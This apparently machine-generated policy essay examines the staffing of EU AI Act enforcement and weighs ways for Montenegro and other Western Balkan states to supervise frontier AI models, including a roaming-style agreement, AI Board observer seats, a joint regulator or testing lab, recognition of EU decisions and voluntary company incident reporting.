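The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission reply reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI puts the number of enforcement staff at about 35, while tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* (2026) gives 37. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

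Touzet wants these few people to concentrate on the developers of the most capable models. That seems right for the largest risks, but officials in Brussels would then be unlikely to spend much time on a €120,000 fraud, even one in Croatia.

EU countries have been slow to set up their own authorities. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming them, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 national contact points. By 17 June, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the AI Act, counted nine countries that had named both types of authority the Act requires, 12 that had partly done so and six that had named none. The six included Croatia, Austria and Belgium, while the nine included Malta, Cyprus and Slovenia, so small size doesn't explain the delays.

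The situation had improved by September, when Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, counted 72 authorities in the EU and the three other EEA countries. He classed only about 7 per cent of the 30 countries, including Bulgaria and Iceland, as having no defined structure. Part of the improvement may come from a looser way of counting. Croatia seems likely to give the work to existing bodies. Its telecoms regulator, HAKOM, visited its Slovenian counterpart, AKOS, to learn how AKOS was preparing and to discuss the staffing problems.

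In July 2026 the Western Balkan six had no AI laws, so they had no authority with a legal duty to supervise frontier models. If they matched the EU AI Office's ratio of enforcement staff to population, Montenegro would have about a twentieth of a full-time post for this work, and all six together would have one or two posts. But a regulator needs a minimum number of specialists to assess even one model, however small the population, so a small state has good reason to share the work.

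### An agreement modelled on roaming

Krivokapić and Muftić propose separate digital agreements that would build on each country's association agreement with the EU. Their model is mobile roaming, on which the Commission recommended negotiating country-by-country agreements in 2026. A country would first have to adopt the relevant EU law and then keep up with later changes. The EU could suspend the benefits if the country fell behind.

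Roaming is only a partial model for an AI agreement. A roaming agreement binds phone companies that have licences and masts in Montenegro, so the local regulator can enforce it, but frontier developers have neither. An AI agreement would have to let the AI Office act on harm in Montenegro, while the Act gives the Office powers over the Union market. The EU might therefore have to change its law for a country it expects to admit within a few years anyway.

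A smaller agreement could rely on Article 78 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. With one in place, the AI Office could tell Montenegro that it had received a report about the bank fraud. Montenegro would need a regulator that could keep information confidential and a few people who could understand the report.

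The strongest objection to the full version concerns sovereignty. Montenegro would have to follow future EU rules without a vote on them, much as Norway does, but without Norway's full access to the single market. That is easier to accept for a few years before joining than indefinitely, as Bosnia might have to. The extra work would also fall on ministries that are already short of staff, and Krivokapić and Muftić themselves warn that complex new duties could overload weak institutions. The monitoring they propose would also have to detect governments that use alignment with the EU as a pretext for restricting rights.

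Like Zašto ne, they point out that disinformation spreads from the region into the EU. Fraud could spread the same way, since a criminal could test messages in Podgorica before sending them to Split.

### Observer seats and a joint regulator

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein already attend the AI Board as observers, according to the Future of Life Institute. EU countries use the Board to coordinate their work on the Act. The Act doesn't apply in any of the three observer countries yet, so Montenegro can't be excluded just because the Act doesn't apply there. The three do have a treaty that is meant to bring the Act into their law, and Montenegro and Albania could argue that joining the EU will do the same for them. Serbia and Bosnia would have a weaker case.

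An observer seat would take little more than one official's time and travel. It would help that official learn how other countries supervise AI and whom to call in Brussels. But it would not give Montenegro a vote or entitle it to see the AI Office's case files, so the country might never have heard about the fraud. EU members may also hesitate to share sensitive discussions with an authority that answers directly to its government, which would be a fair concern about AKSHI, Albania's proposed supervisor.

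A joint regulator for all six countries could, in principle, do more. Employing 12 specialists at €80,000 each a year, including overheads, would cost €960,000 a year, or about six cents per inhabitant. The regulator could test models in the region's languages, receive complaints and negotiate with companies on behalf of 16 million people.

To give a joint AI regulator legal power, the six Western Balkan states would need a treaty, and each parliament would have to let a foreign body issue orders at home. Serbia doesn't recognise Kosovo and is unlikely to accept an order signed by a Kosovar director. All six can join common institutions, as they have with the Energy Community and the Transport Community, but the EU is a party to both, and the rules are already EU law. The regulator would also lose Montenegro and then Albania as they joined the EU, perhaps only a few years after it opened.

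A shared testing laboratory seems more realistic. It needs no power over companies or citizens, so it mostly avoids the sovereignty problem. It would also be harder for a government to misuse. After the fraud, the laboratory could test whether the model still helped write fake bank messages in Albanian and send the results to the company and the AI Office.

### Recognising the EU's decisions

Montenegro's parliament could also pass a short law making certain decisions of the AI Office binding in Montenegro. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU, the company would have to withdraw it in Montenegro too. This would close one of the clearest gaps. The state would not have to evaluate the model itself, and a few lawyers could run the system.

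The company would need a way to challenge the order in a Montenegrin court, whose judges might not be able to see the confidential evidence behind it. A rule that automatically adopted EU orders might also conflict with the constitution, because it would hand future decisions to an institution in which Montenegro has no vote. Parliament could reduce both problems by letting a national authority decide case by case and ending the Montenegrin order whenever an EU court overturned the EU one.

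A bigger practical weakness is that there may be few decisions to recognise. According to the European Commission, the AI Office has held technical compliance dialogues with providers since August 2025 about how they reduce systemic risks. If a company agrees in such a dialogue to change its safeguards, Podgorica has no order to recognise, though this doesn't matter if the change is to the shared model.

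Governments could misuse this law as well. If the EU issued an order about one feature of a chatbot, a minister might block the whole chatbot and blame Brussels. Albania's ban on TikTok shows that this is plausible. The law should therefore allow no measure stricter than the EU's and require a court to approve any block.

### Asking the companies

Voluntary commitments need no treaty or new law. A developer could send small states a copy of any incident report that concerns them, accept complaints in their languages, and publish how often its models refuse harmful requests in Albanian or Macedonian. Sending a copy of an incident report takes almost no extra work for a company that already writes one for the EU.

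A company can stop keeping a voluntary promise whenever it likes. Making the promise public gives outsiders some leverage, since American regulators can act against a company that deceives its customers, as they did against Facebook over facial recognition. But they may not take much interest when the people affected are in Montenegro.

Incident reports could also put users at risk, because they may contain what users typed. A government could ask for "incidents" to find out who had used a chatbot to write about corruption. Companies should therefore leave out users' identities and conversations, and release those only through a court. For the fraud in Podgorica, a short warning that someone was using the model to imitate a named bank, with a description of the fake page, would have been enough. If it had arrived while the messages were still going out, the bank could have blocked transfers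 and warned its customers.
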